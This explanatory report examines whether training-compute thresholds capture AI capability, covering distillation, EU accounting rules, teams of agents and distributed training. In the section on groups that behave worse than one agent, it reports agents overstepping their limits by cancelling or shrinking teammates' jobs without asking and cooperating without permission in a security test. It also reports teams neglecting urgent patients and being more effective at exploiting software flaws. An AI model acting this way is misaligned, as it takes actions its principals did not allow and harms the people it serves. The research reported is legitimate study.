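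The two 32-billion-parameter rows give a fairer comparison because both models started from the same Qwen base. DeepSeek trained one with more than 10,000 steps of RL and no teacher, and the distilled one beat it on every test, by 26 points on AIME. Training on a teacher's answers improved a model of this size more than RL on its own attempts did, and used much less compute. DeepSeek did not follow distillation with RL, though Guo and colleagues expect this would have improved the students further.

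### Ability outside the tested tasks

Abilities can transfer unevenly, as the smallest student model shows. It has 1.5 billion parameters and scored three times as high as GPT-4o on the AIME mathematics test, but it scored 16 points lower on science questions and about half as high on programming. A regulator who tested only its mathematics would have greatly overestimated its overall ability.

Epoch AI converted the students' scores into savings in pretraining compute. The saving was several orders of magnitude on MATH but only severalfold on GPQA. This difference suggests that any single estimate of the compute saved by distillation depends as much on the test as on the method.

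Factual knowledge seems to transfer worst. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's "mini" models, which it believes OpenAI distilled from larger ones, often do worse on tasks that need a lot of recall. In DeepSeek's comparisons, OpenAI's o1-mini scored 90% on MATH, against 96% for o1, but 7% on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, against 47% for o1. One would expect this gap if a few billion tokens of worked solutions can teach a model how to work through problems but contain few facts about anything else, and if a small model has less room to store facts.

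However, human voters who compared answers from GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini preferred the larger model only about 56% of the time. The Allen Institute for AI's Olmo 3, whose training included distillation, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens. Because distillation was only one part of Olmo 3's training, Epoch AI treats sixfold as an upper limit on the saving from distillation. It tentatively concludes that distillation can reduce the compute needed severalfold across a broad set of tasks, but would be surprised if a student model a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same breadth.

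None of this evidence tests long, open-ended work, where a student would have to recover from situations that its teacher's examples never covered.

### How far behind Chinese models are

Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into one score, estimates that Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. Other estimates from 2026 are similar. NDTV, an Indian broadcaster, reports that a study by the UK's AI Security Institute put leading open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download), such as GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten for most of 2025.

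The lead has probably grown since then. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites an Epoch AI estimate of six to seven months between GLM 5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5, and suggests the gap could reach nine months. The leading Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, has a combined test score of 47 from the firm Artificial Analysis, compared with 65 for Claude Fable 5.2. The Chinese models lost ground when Artificial Analysis recently changed its tests, which fits the suspicion that some of their ability is narrow. But the American models also improved sharply in the same weeks.

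These figures measure how long ago the American frontier was where the Chinese models are now, as scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* The time China would need to reach today's frontier has to be forecast, and it could be longer. The measured gap also jumps whenever somebody releases a model. In July 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K3 performed near the frontier at a 40% lower price, which Axios covered in *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Within months, K3's successor was 18 points behind. The newsletter ChinaTalk adds about two months to the American lead because Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models in-house for a while, whereas Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly.

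### Distillation and the other benefits of following

ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese models would be 13 to 14 months behind American ones, instead of six to seven, if their developers could not follow the American leaders. It calls this effect "drafting", after cyclists who ride in another rider's slipstream. Distillation is one part of drafting. Followers can also adopt methods that leaders have proved, learn from publications and conversations, and buy training data and RL environments for a fraction of what the leaders paid a few months earlier. Hardware also gets cheaper, so a company that trains later pays less for the same number of operations.

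The estimate relies on work by the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank. According to ChinaTalk, IFP calculates from past trends that the top American companies' roughly 16-fold advantage in computing power should alone give them a lead of about 13 months. It then uses evidence such as DeepSeek's distillation experiments to estimate that Chinese companies recover about 6.5 of those months by distilling.

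The relation that Ho and colleagues fitted between compute and ability gives a rough check. Sixteen times as much compute adds 0.168 × ln 16, or 0.47 points, on their scale, and the best models were gaining about 0.55 points a year. This implies a lead of about 10 months, somewhat below IFP's figure but of the same order. If ability grows with the logarithm of compute, recovering half the lead is equivalent to using four times as much compute, which agrees with Epoch AI's "several-fold". The agreement is weaker than it looks, because both estimates rely on the same experiments with R1.

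IFP estimates that the American advantage in computing is worth 13 months and that distillation recovers 6.5 of them. The remaining 6.5 months almost exactly match the observed gap, which would mean that proven methods and cheaper data contributed almost nothing. That is hard to believe, so either the American advantage is worth more than 13 months or distillation recovers less than 6.5. ChinaTalk leans towards the first explanation and suspects that the full benefit of being a follower is somewhat larger than IFP's estimate for distillation alone.

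*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (Beren, 2026) takes nearly the opposite view. Beren, who works at Zyphra, an AI company that itself trains on other models' outputs, argues that such data mainly gets a model started on a kind of problem. In this view, the large gains then come from RL on the model's own attempts, where another model's answers are of little use. Beren says American companies do something similar by paying experts to write out solutions, and that Chinese companies could also hire experts if they lost access to American models, though this would cost them more.

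R1-Zero, which learned to reason without a teacher, is Beren's best evidence, though V3's web data weakens the example a little. Guo and colleagues also ran RL on a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model from August 2024, before any reasoning model existed to copy, and its AIME score rose to 22%, compared with 8% for the standard version. So a teacher isn't necessary, but the 32-billion-parameter comparison shows that one can help a great deal, at least for smaller models. Beren and Epoch AI disagree less than they seem to, because Epoch AI also expects followers to need large RL programmes of their own.

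Epoch AI doubts that copying methods closes much of the gap with leading AI companies. Copying can be quick, and academics came close to reproducing the protein-structure system AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release. But a company that copies a method still has to find out what works and then spend perhaps three months on a new training run, while the leaders keep improving their models. MiniMax and Zhipu AI, two Chinese developers, still use much more computing on experiments than on final training runs. American companies also learn from open Chinese models.

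Chinese progress in 2027 may not show how much distillation matters, because American companies tightened access to their models in late 2026, at about the same time as the United States tightened its rules on renting chips. Anthropic had accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and others of training on Claude's outputs on an industrial scale, while several leading Chinese companies reject the idea that distillation explains their progress. According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic's early evidence is that the amount of data distillers collect has since fallen by 90 to 99%. If Chinese progress slowed as a result, that would count against Beren, but the chip rules could also cause a wider gap.

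### What the European rule counts

The European Commission requires developers to count the computing used to produce any parameters they build on, but a developer that trains on another model's outputs need not count the computing used to train that model. It counts only the computing used to generate the outputs, and only if they are not public. This includes outputs the developer discards, so if the model generates 100 answers and the developer keeps ten, the computing for all 100 counts.

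Suppose a teacher model took 10^26 FLOP to train and has 100 billion active parameters. Generating 100 billion tokens with it, which is Epoch AI's guess at what MiniMax may have obtained from Claude, takes 2 × 10^22 FLOP. If the student model's own pretraining took 5 × 10^24 FLOP, the total that counts under the law is 5.02 × 10^24, about half the European threshold of 10^25. Including the teacher's training would raise the total to 1.05 × 10^26, about ten times the threshold. Counting the compute used to generate data barely changes the total in this case, but it would matter for a developer that kept only one answer in a thousand. Ending up with 100 billion tokens would then take 2 × 10^25 FLOP, twice the threshold. A developer that buys answers from a closed model also has to guess how many operations each token took, since the seller keeps the model's size secret.

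The exception for public data exists because nobody can reliably tell model-generated text from other text on the web. As worded, it also seems to let a developer publish the data it generated and then leave the computation used to generate it out of its total.

Counting all of the teacher's compute toward the student would cause worse problems. Ten students of a teacher trained with 10^26 operations would each be assigned all 10^26, so a model as small as the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model would rank with the strongest in the world. For DeepSeek's own models, the sum would be circular. DeepSeek built R1 from V3's pretrained version, then used a model from the R1 series to improve the reasoning of the finished V3, and R1 in turn trained on some of V3's data. Adding each teacher's total to its student's would count the same pretraining run repeatedly. The total for any model trained on recent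 web pages would also have to include compute from every chatbot whose answers people have posted there.

Adding a share of the teacher's training compute to the student's total, in proportion to the number of teacher tokens the student trained on, would avoid double counting. But a popular teacher generates so many tokens for its customers that the share would be close to zero, however much the student learned.

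It is also unclear how the rules apply to companies that distil their own models. The Commission names distillation as one reason the boundaries of a model are hard to draw. It counts later development as part of the same model, so a small model that a company distils from its own flagship could, on a broad reading, count as the same model and carry the same duties. If a rival distilled an equally capable model from the flagship's outputs, that model would have its own, much smaller compute total, and the Commission would have to designate it individually to bring it under the stricter rules.

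## Teams of AI agents compared with one agent

The amount of computing used to train a model is the same whether its owner runs one copy or ten thousand. Companies increasingly run many copies together as agents, which work towards a goal over many steps and use tools. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that about 10,000 agents had answered a question about fluid motion that had been open for roughly 90 years. Controlled studies of much smaller teams have found results ranging from large gains to large losses compared with one agent, and the amount of computing a team uses explains only part of the difference.

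### Repeated attempts and a reliable check

The simplest team is a set of copies of one model that all try the same problem without communicating. Their chance of success is the same as if one model made that many independent attempts, so if each attempt succeeds 2% of the time, 100 attempts have an 87% chance of producing at least one success. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) examined this with Pythia, a family of open language models, on 128 competition mathematics problems. On each problem, the chance that every attempt failed shrank exponentially with the number of attempts, as independent attempts would predict.

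The average over all problems improved much more slowly, because some problems were far harder than others. Suppose a model solves half the problems in a set 10% of the time and the other half once in 10,000 attempts. With 100 attempts per problem it solves about 50% of the set. With 1,000 it solves 55%, and with 10,000 it solves 82%. The gain from a larger team therefore depends on how many problems one agent can solve but rarely does. A test that allows one attempt per problem can't identify these, since a problem with a 1-in-10,000 chance and a problem with no chance both score zero.

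Making many attempts at a problem helps only if the correct one can be identified. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), an 8-billion-parameter Llama model produced at least one correct answer to 82.9% of a set of mathematics problems with 100 attempts per problem, and to 98.44% with 10,000. Majority votes and reward models could not reliably pick out the rare correct answers, and the share of problems they got right fell further behind these figures as the number of attempts grew.

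An imperfect checker limits how often repeated attempts can succeed. Suppose a model is right in 2% of its attempts, and the checker accepts every right answer but also 1% of the wrong ones. Of 10,000 attempts, 200 are right and 98 are wrong but accepted, so an accepted answer is right about two thirds of the time. More attempts do not change that ratio. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) cites earlier research in which wrong programs that passed their tests limited the value of repeated attempts, and the best number of attempts was often small. Proof checkers almost never accept a wrong answer, which is one reason very large teams have done well in mathematics.

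### Shared blind spots

Copies of one model vary by chance but have the same weaknesses. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured this on questions that ask for a rough estimate of a quantity. After subtracting the team's average error on each question, the correlation between two teammates' errors was close to zero, between −0.01 and 0.03. Averaging over more copies removes this random variation but not the model's typical error on the question.

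Mixing different models helped little. Two different models' average errors on the same question had a correlation of about 0.65, by measures robust to outliers. If the errors of 15 models were independent, pooling their answers would shrink the error by a factor of √15, or about 3.9. In three of the four comparisons in the paper's tables, pooling 14 or 15 models shrank it by 4% or less. Removing the suspect questions changed the models' common error by only about 5%, so mistakes in the answer key were not its main cause.

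When models make the same mistakes, a majority vote can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), for 98.4% of the questions, at least one of 15 models answered correctly. A majority vote of the 15 was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, because the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors overlap more among more accurate models and among models from the same developer, so a team of the best available models may share more of its errors than a team of weaker ones.

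Similar agents can also waste capacity by making the same choice. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents chose between two services that could complete eight jobs if six agents picked one and two picked the other. Agents with the same information often picked the same service and left capacity unused. Giving each agent a different random number reduced this waste. In two of the models, groups with different numbers completed more jobs than groups with the same number, even though agents picked each service at nearly the same overall rate in both cases.

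### Divided work and separate memories

A model can consider only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. An agent's window fills up as it reads documents and tries things. Each agent on a team has its own window, so the team can consider more text at once than a single agent can.

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a product that divides research among several AI agents. A lead agent plans the research, saves the plan in case its context window overflows, and starts subagents that search different aspects of the question at the same time and return condensed results. On Anthropic's internal research test, a team with Claude Opus 4 as lead and Claude Sonnet 4 as subagents beat Opus 4 alone by 90.2%. For example, the team found all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500 share index, while the single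 agent searched for them one after another and failed.

Teams of agents use more tokens than one agent, so comparing their performance doesn't isolate the effect of teamwork. Anthropic's agents typically used about four times as many tokens as a chat, and its teams about 15 times as many, so a team used nearly four times as many as a single agent. On BrowseComp, a test of finding hard-to-locate information on the web, the number of tokens alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Anthropic concluded that teams work mainly because they help use enough tokens on a problem. Model quality also mattered a great deal. Upgrading from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4 improved performance more than doubling the number of tokens Sonnet 3.7 could use.

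Dividing a task among agents also adds the work of coordinating them. Early versions of Anthropic's system started 50 subagents for simple questions, and agents distracted one another with updates. When the lead agent gave vague instructions about a semiconductor shortage, one subagent researched the car industry's 2021 chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's research on current supply chains. In mid-2025, Anthropic considered teams a poor fit for tasks in which agents must share the same context or depend heavily on one another, including most coding. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that when agents built web applications, tokens used per agent fell as the team grew to about eight agents and then rose again. Token use does not show whether larger teams built better applications.

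### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. The open question was whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time, at which point the equations stop describing a real fluid. This question is one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. OpenAI's agents proved that a smooth outside force can cause such a breakdown in a fluid that starts at rest.

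OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes the run. On 1 September, after hearing rumours that somebody had solved two of the prize problems, the company set an unreleased model to work on all the remaining ones. The agents could run code, read a stored copy of the web, and send messages within their own group. OpenAI asked some groups to prove that fluids always stay smooth and others to prove that they can break down.

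About 100 agents then solved a related problem in roughly 50 hours, showing that the Euler equations, which leave out a fluid's internal friction, can break down without any outside force. OpenAI's staff took this as a sign that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target, so they moved agents over from other problems and gave them the Euler result. Later, the staff used Codex, the company's coding tool, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others. The group that found the proof had received ideas from other groups and had about 10,000 agents running at once. It finished about 88 hours after the first agents started.

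GPT-6 Astra, a weaker model than the one that found the proof, then spent 17 hours translating it into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. According to Quanta Magazine, this check gave mathematicians confidence in the result.

OpenAI has not published a run with one agent of the same model, or with 10,000 agents of an older one, so nobody can say exactly how much the team contributed. The model clearly mattered. OpenAI started the effort partly because the new model had improved sharply on its tests, and switched the agents to a version with more training during the run. The Euler result, which took a hundredth as many agents, also suggests that the model could do exceptional mathematics in a much smaller team.

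The team's clearest contribution was speed. If all 10,000 agents had worked for the whole 88 hours, they would have done 880,000 hours of work, about a century for one agent. Much of that work probably went to ideas that failed, but nobody could have known in advance which ones to skip. OpenAI also ran groups on opposite versions of the question, so it didn't have to guess whether the answer was a proof or a disproof. The agents sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens, or one message for every 48,000 tokens, so they did most of their work alone. Staff did some of the coordinating by choosing the target and arranging the exchange of ideas.

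Small groups of agents have also found new mathematics. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that an unreleased version of Claude had tried 650 ideas for proving the Riemann hypothesis without success. When the employee running the model told it to try again, it coordinated about 60 subagents for a day and a half and found a better lower bound on a related quantity. The two sessions used 31 million output tokens, about one four-thousandth of the Navier–Stokes total, but the advance was much smaller.

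Two people using language models made a similar advance on the Euler equations after a year of work. Scientific American reports that Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, had proved by 15 August that the equations can break down. Their proof covers fluids with an outside force, so it differs from OpenAI's result. The rumours that prompted OpenAI's effort turned out to be about their work, and this led to a public dispute over credit. OpenAI says that its staff and agents did not see the work before its release, but that it cannot rule out a small contribution from anonymised data about the two researchers' use of its products.

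### Teams and single agents on equal budgets

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) tested whether teams of agents still outperform one agent when they get no more thinking tokens. Each question required linking several facts, and the teams used five arrangements, including a debate and a chain of agents that each took one step. With a budget of 500 thinking tokens, the single agent answered 39.0% of questions correctly and the debating team 38.0%, averaged across four models and two sets of questions. With 100 tokens, the debating team led by 37.0% to 29.0%, but the models barely reasoned at that budget. At every budget above 100 tokens, no team did significantly better than the single agent.

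Their explanation relies on the data processing inequality, a result from information theory. A message that an agent writes from its notes can't contain more information about the answer than the notes do. An agent with the full notes can therefore always do at least as well as one that has only the message, because it could write the same message and then reason from it. The argument assumes that an agent makes perfect use of its notes, which real models do not, especially when the notes are long or full of irrelevant material. In those conditions, a team that filters the material well may match or outperform a single agent. The argument also doesn't apply when the team uses more compute than the single agent.

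Tran and Kiela also found that nominally equal budgets can favour teams. A single call to Google's Gemini models used far less than its thinking budget, while a team made several calls and so produced more visible reasoning. Some reported advantages of teams may come from differences like this in how much of the budget was used.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with teams on tasks where agents act over many steps. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with up to four agents in a team. Agents in independent teams never communicated, and a final step only joined their outputs. Centralised teams had a lead agent that directed the others, decentralised teams had agents that debated, and hybrid teams combined a lead with direct messages between agents. All the systems had the same tools and the same limit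 on total rounds of work. The table gives the average score of one agent and how much better or worse the best and worst kinds of team did.

| Tasks | One agent | Best kind of team | Worst kind of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Office work with many tools | 62.9% | +5.6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
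| Repairing software | 52.2% | −2.1% | −14.9% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% | −70.0% |

Using a team had an average effect of −0.3% across all the tasks and kinds of team. Financial analysis split naturally into parts, so one agent read regulatory news, another read company filings and a third examined the effect on operations. A single agent covered each of these less deeply. The Minecraft tasks were short chains in which every step depended on the last. To build a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and built the wall. The team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check an inventory that all of them could already see, and a third to build the wall.

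Kim and colleagues found that teams tend to stop helping once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time, because there is less left to gain while the overhead of coordination stays the same. Their own data fit this rule only roughly. Teams barely helped on the command-line tasks, although single agents scored well below 45%. On the office tasks, single agents scored well above 45%, but debating teams still did slightly better. Their full statistical model explains about 37% of the variation between systems, although it correctly predicted the best arrangement for 87% of the cases they held back to test it.

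Kim and colleagues also tried to measure how errors spread. Independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times, because a lead agent catches some mistakes before they reach the final answer. Those figures measure the extra work that coordination failures caused. Teams failed tasks only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as one agent did, and the amplification figures did not help predict performance once the researchers accounted for other factors.

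These results come from teams of at most four agents, so they can't show what thousands of agents would do. Each system also attempted only 20 problems on the software and command-line tasks. The results still show that the amount of computing is a poor predictor of performance across different kinds of task, because similar amounts produced both an 81% gain and a 70% loss.

### Groups that behave worse than one agent

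In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested whether a team of agents makes the same choices as a single copy of the same model. In one experiment, agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Doing both was impossible because treating just enough sick patients to reach 95% already brought the average to $1,445, so the result showed which goal the agents sacrificed.

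With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, a team of one manager and eight coders caught 59 percentage points less of the sepsis cases than a single agent did. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 5 or less for two weaker models. In a second experiment, the agents built a news recommender and had to weigh misinformation against page views. The gap was smallest for Mythos Preview, at 3 points, and 12 to 17 points for the other models. A good result for a model's team on one task therefore did not predict its result on the other.

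Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Each coder worked on one part and was less likely than a single agent to test the whole program, notice that it missed sick patients or try to fix it. In their analysis, those three behaviours accounted for 84% of the sepsis gap but much less of the gap in the recommender experiment. Neither reviewing one another's work nor using a group chat reliably helped. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with a designated safety lead who could change any part of the program. All the models were Claude models, so other companies' models may behave differently.

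The agents in those experiments worked for one client. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) gave each user a separate agent and had the users share something limited, such as a budget, a clinic's calendar or a food order. It compared these teams with one coordinating agent that served everybody. In the budget experiment, 4 to 16 researchers wanted more computing than was available overnight. The score was the value of the completed work as a percentage of the value under the best possible plan. A single Claude Opus 5 coordinator scored 64%, while teams of Opus 5 agents scored 30% when they could message one another and 7% when they could not.

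Many agents did nothing, and the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10% as teams grew from four to sixteen. Some OpenAI and Qwen agents instead stopped or shrank their teammates' jobs without asking, four to seven times per session on average. Sessions with such interference usually scored higher than other sessions of the same scenario, so judging teams by total output would have favored it.

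Small changes recovered much of the loss. A lead told to rank jobs by value put teams of four and eight ahead of the coordinator, but not teams of sixteen. In the clinic experiment, agents often knew that a patient's case was urgent but still offered a later date or a place on a waiting list. Stricter booking rules raised the success rate of Opus 5 teams from 70.5% to 95.3%, compared with 84.3% for the coordinator. The model stayed the same throughout, so its total training compute would not have reflected any of these differences. Agents can also cooperate without permission, as OpenAI's did during a security test in July 2026.

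### General ability from many limited systems

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, a Google DeepMind paper, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) extend the argument about teams to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means a single system that can do any task people routinely do. They argue that AGI might first appear as a "patchwork" of limited agents that pass work to one another, none of which is general alone.

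Their example is a financial report. One agent searches for news and company filings, another extracts figures from them, a third writes code to analyse the figures, and a fourth assigns the work and writes the summary. No single agent has all the skills or tools needed, but together they produce the report. They expect companies to favour such groups because specialist agents can do routine work more cheaply than a top model. Common standards for connecting agents to tools and to one another would make the specialists easier to combine. A better system for assigning tasks could then suddenly make the whole network more capable, without a new model. If integration stays costly, agents will have few connections to one another and any general ability will arrive later.

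They accept that this describes a future network rather than today's agents, that a patchwork might not arrive at any clear moment, and that including human helpers could make the idea trivial. They reply that a patchwork that included people would still count in a weaker sense if the agents set the goals and hired people only for narrow tasks.

The example may show a difference in tools rather than in intelligence. One capable agent with a search engine, a document reader and a code interpreter could write the report, and Tran and Kiela's argument suggests that it might do so better by keeping everything in one context. Specialist agents help most if their weaknesses differ. But Tomašev and colleagues also count it as an advantage that digital agents can be copies of one model, which makes their aims easier to keep in line. Copies share blind spots, so a network of them loses some of the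 benefit of specialisation.

For almost every question in the Colombian law test, at least one model in the group had the right answer, which is a small example of the patchwork idea. But voting could not identify which model was right. A network would need a way to route each question to the agent that can answer it, or a way to check the answers. With either, it can do much better than its individual agents. Similarly, in the experiments of Paliskara and colleagues, groups of agents with no leader did badly, and adding a single role greatly improved them. That supports the warning about sudden jumps more than the idea that general ability will emerge without anybody organising it.

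### Which tasks reward numbers

Extra agents help most when the work splits into parts that need little discussion, when there is more material than one agent can hold, or when many attempts are possible and success is easy to check. Searching software for exploitable flaws fits all of these, since an attacker can divide the code among agents and confirm a flaw by using it to break in. Srinivasan and colleagues cite earlier research in which teams of agents exploited previously unknown flaws substantially more often than single agents did. Designing a biological weapon would probably benefit less from extra agents, because the decisive check is a slow laboratory experiment, though agents could still divide up the reading.

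Adding a team's computing to the training total would not fix the gap in a compute threshold. Even if OpenAI's model had a trillion active parameters, writing 130 billion tokens would take about 2.6 × 10^23 operations, roughly a quarter of one percent of the 10^26 threshold. Reading messages and documents would add to that, but the total would probably still be small compared with a large training run. A rule based on dollars would also miss such a team. Willison calculates that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used across all the problems it attempted would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, while training a leading model costs hundreds of millions.

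Single-agent tests are more informative than training compute totals, because a single agent's score gives some idea of whether a team will help. They can still mislead in both directions, since an agent that fails every time may have a small chance of success that thousands of attempts would reveal, and a careful agent may become careless in a group. Tomašev and colleagues suggest tracking the hardest tasks that the best teams can complete. This would be expensive for the largest teams, since OpenAI put the cost of the Navier–Stokes solution in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Schaeffer and colleagues reduce the testing needed in some cases by estimating, from a modest number of attempts, how success rates vary across problems, then forecasting what many more attempts would achieve. In tests on artificial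 data, their method needed 100 to 10,000 times fewer attempts than the usual one for the same accuracy. It works only for agents that try the same problem separately, so it would not have predicted the gains from sharing ideas between groups.

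## Training one model across many separate sites

Developers can divide a model's training among data centres in different regions or among volunteers on the internet. A compute threshold counts the total operations wherever they take place, so location affects how well the threshold reflects capability only if a model trained across many sites is weaker than one trained with the same number of operations in a single cluster. In controlled tests with two to eight sites, the difference has been small, but it grew with the number of sites.

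### Why training needs fast links

In ordinary training, the chips split each batch of text among themselves. Each chip calculates its own corrections to the parameters, called gradients, and the chips average these before starting the next batch so that every copy of the model changes in the same way. The gradients include one number for every parameter, so the chips exchange something as large as the model at every step. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* puts the pace at several exchanges per second. Data centres manage this with special cables and switches, which is why some export rules have used the speed of chip-to-chip links as a legal criterion.

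The internet is far too slow for ordinary training, which exchanges gradients after every step. A model with 10 billion parameters, at 4 bytes each, has 40 gigabytes of gradients. A link of 1 gigabit per second carries 0.125 gigabytes per second, so one transfer takes 320 seconds. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) puts the calculation between transfers at about 0.8 seconds in a simulation, so the chips would be idle more than 99% of the time. Prime Intellect, a company that organises training over the internet, assumes 2 bytes per parameter in its own example, which halves the transfer time but doesn't solve the problem. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training a model of DeepSeek-V3's full size, 671 billion parameters, in the ordinary way over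 home connections would take 5,000 years.

### Merging every few hundred steps

DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication", reduces the traffic by letting the copies drift apart for a while. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, proposed it at Google DeepMind. Each site holds a full copy of the model and its own share of the data, and trains for a fixed number of steps without contacting the others. It then works out how far its parameters have moved. The sites average these changes:

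average change = (1/M) × sum over M sites of (shared starting parameters − site's new parameters)

A second optimiser treats the average as a gradient and uses it to update the shared starting parameters. It also carries over some of the direction of earlier merges, which works much better than just averaging the copies. Every site then copies the updated model and starts again.

If the sites merge their copies of the model every 500 steps, the 320-second transfer in the example adds an average of only 0.64 seconds per step, and the chips would be busy a little over half the time. Later versions of the method reduce the idle time by sending less precise numbers and by continuing to train during the transfer.

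Merging less often also changes what the model learns. Between merges, each copy learns from different text, and averaging their changes does not give the same result as training one model on all of it. Douillard and colleagues reported that training across eight sites performed as well as ordinary training with 500 times less communication, but their experiments did not settle whether this held when both used the same total number of operations. A commenter on *INTELLECT-1 Release*, a forum post about a later model, pointed out that eight sites use eight times as much computing per step as one. After 8,000 of their 64,000 steps, the sites had used as much computing as the entire ordinary run, and their error had barely begun to fall.

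### The penalty at equal operations

Charles and colleagues compared ordinary training with DiLoCo on models of nine sizes, giving both methods the same number of tokens and merging the DiLoCo copies every 30 steps. The table shows how much higher or lower the loss was with DiLoCo than with ordinary training.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Loss, ordinary training | 2 copies | 4 copies | 8 copies |
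|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 million | 1.8 billion | 3.167 | +0.5% | +1.5% | +3.1% |
| 550 million | 11 billion | 2.653 | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | 48 billion | 2.326 | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 4 billion | 80 billion | 2.224 | −0.2% | +0.2% | not run |
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 2.090 | −0.2% | +0.3% | not run |

Loss falls slowly as compute grows, so even a small percentage gap in loss can take many operations to close. Converting roughly from the losses of neighbouring models in the study, eight copies of the 90-million-parameter model needed about 80% more operations to match ordinary training. Eight copies of the 2.4-billion-parameter model needed about 27% more, and four copies of the 10-billion-parameter model needed about 9% more.

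The penalty grew with the number of copies at every model size. It shrank as models got larger, up to 2.4 billion parameters, but whether it keeps shrinking beyond that is less clear. With four copies, it was 0.26% at 2.4 billion parameters, 0.18% at 4 billion and 0.29% at 10 billion. The rise at 10 billion may be because Charles and colleagues tuned the settings separately for each model up to 2.4 billion parameters but used predicted settings for the two largest.

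Two copies beat ordinary training at the larger sizes, but a single copy with the second optimiser beat it at every size. At 10 billion parameters, one copy and two copies had the same loss, so splitting up the work did not cause the improvement. A company with one big cluster could use the second optimiser too. Measured against the single copy, four copies were about 0.5% worse at 10 billion parameters, not 0.3%.

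Epoch AI estimates from the same study that going from one site to eight is like losing a third of the training compute, so a developer would need 1.5 times as much to compensate. If every further eightfold increase in sites required another 1.5 times as much, training across 10,000 sites would take six times as many operations as training in one cluster. Epoch AI calls this a naive extrapolation, and the study tested no more than eight copies. Even a sixfold increase in operations would equal only about one year of progress in methods, at the central rate of about sixfold a year in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*.

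In ordinary DiLoCo, the sites wait for one another at each merge. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Google's Decoupled DiLoCo Team, 2026) tests a version in which the sites send their changes to a central program that merges whatever has arrived, so a broken site doesn't hold up the rest. With eight groups of chips, models of 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters did about as well on tests as models trained the ordinary way on the same number of tokens, and so did two mixture-of-experts models. A 5-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens averaged 69.8% on text tests, compared with 70.1% for ordinary training.

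Test averages are a blunter measure than loss. Ordinary runs of that model varied between 69.7% and 70.1% just from different simulated hardware failures, so a penalty of a few percent in compute could easily go unnoticed. After identical post-training, the distributed model was almost 3 points worse than the ordinary one on a knowledge test and almost 12 points better on school mathematics, so these results don't clearly favor either method. The team also acknowledges that Acker and colleagues (2025) found their own variant of DiLoCo worse than ordinary training, so the result depends on how well developers implement the method.

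In *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), the same team reports training a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, more than 20 times faster than conventional methods could over such links.

### Runs over the public internet

Google trains across its own sites, but other developers have pooled computers from many owners. Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1, from late 2024, has 10 billion parameters and was trained on a trillion tokens, using about 6 × 10^22 FLOP. At its peak, the training run used 14 sites with eight Nvidia H100 chips each. The sites trained for about 38 minutes at a time and then took about eight minutes to merge their updates.

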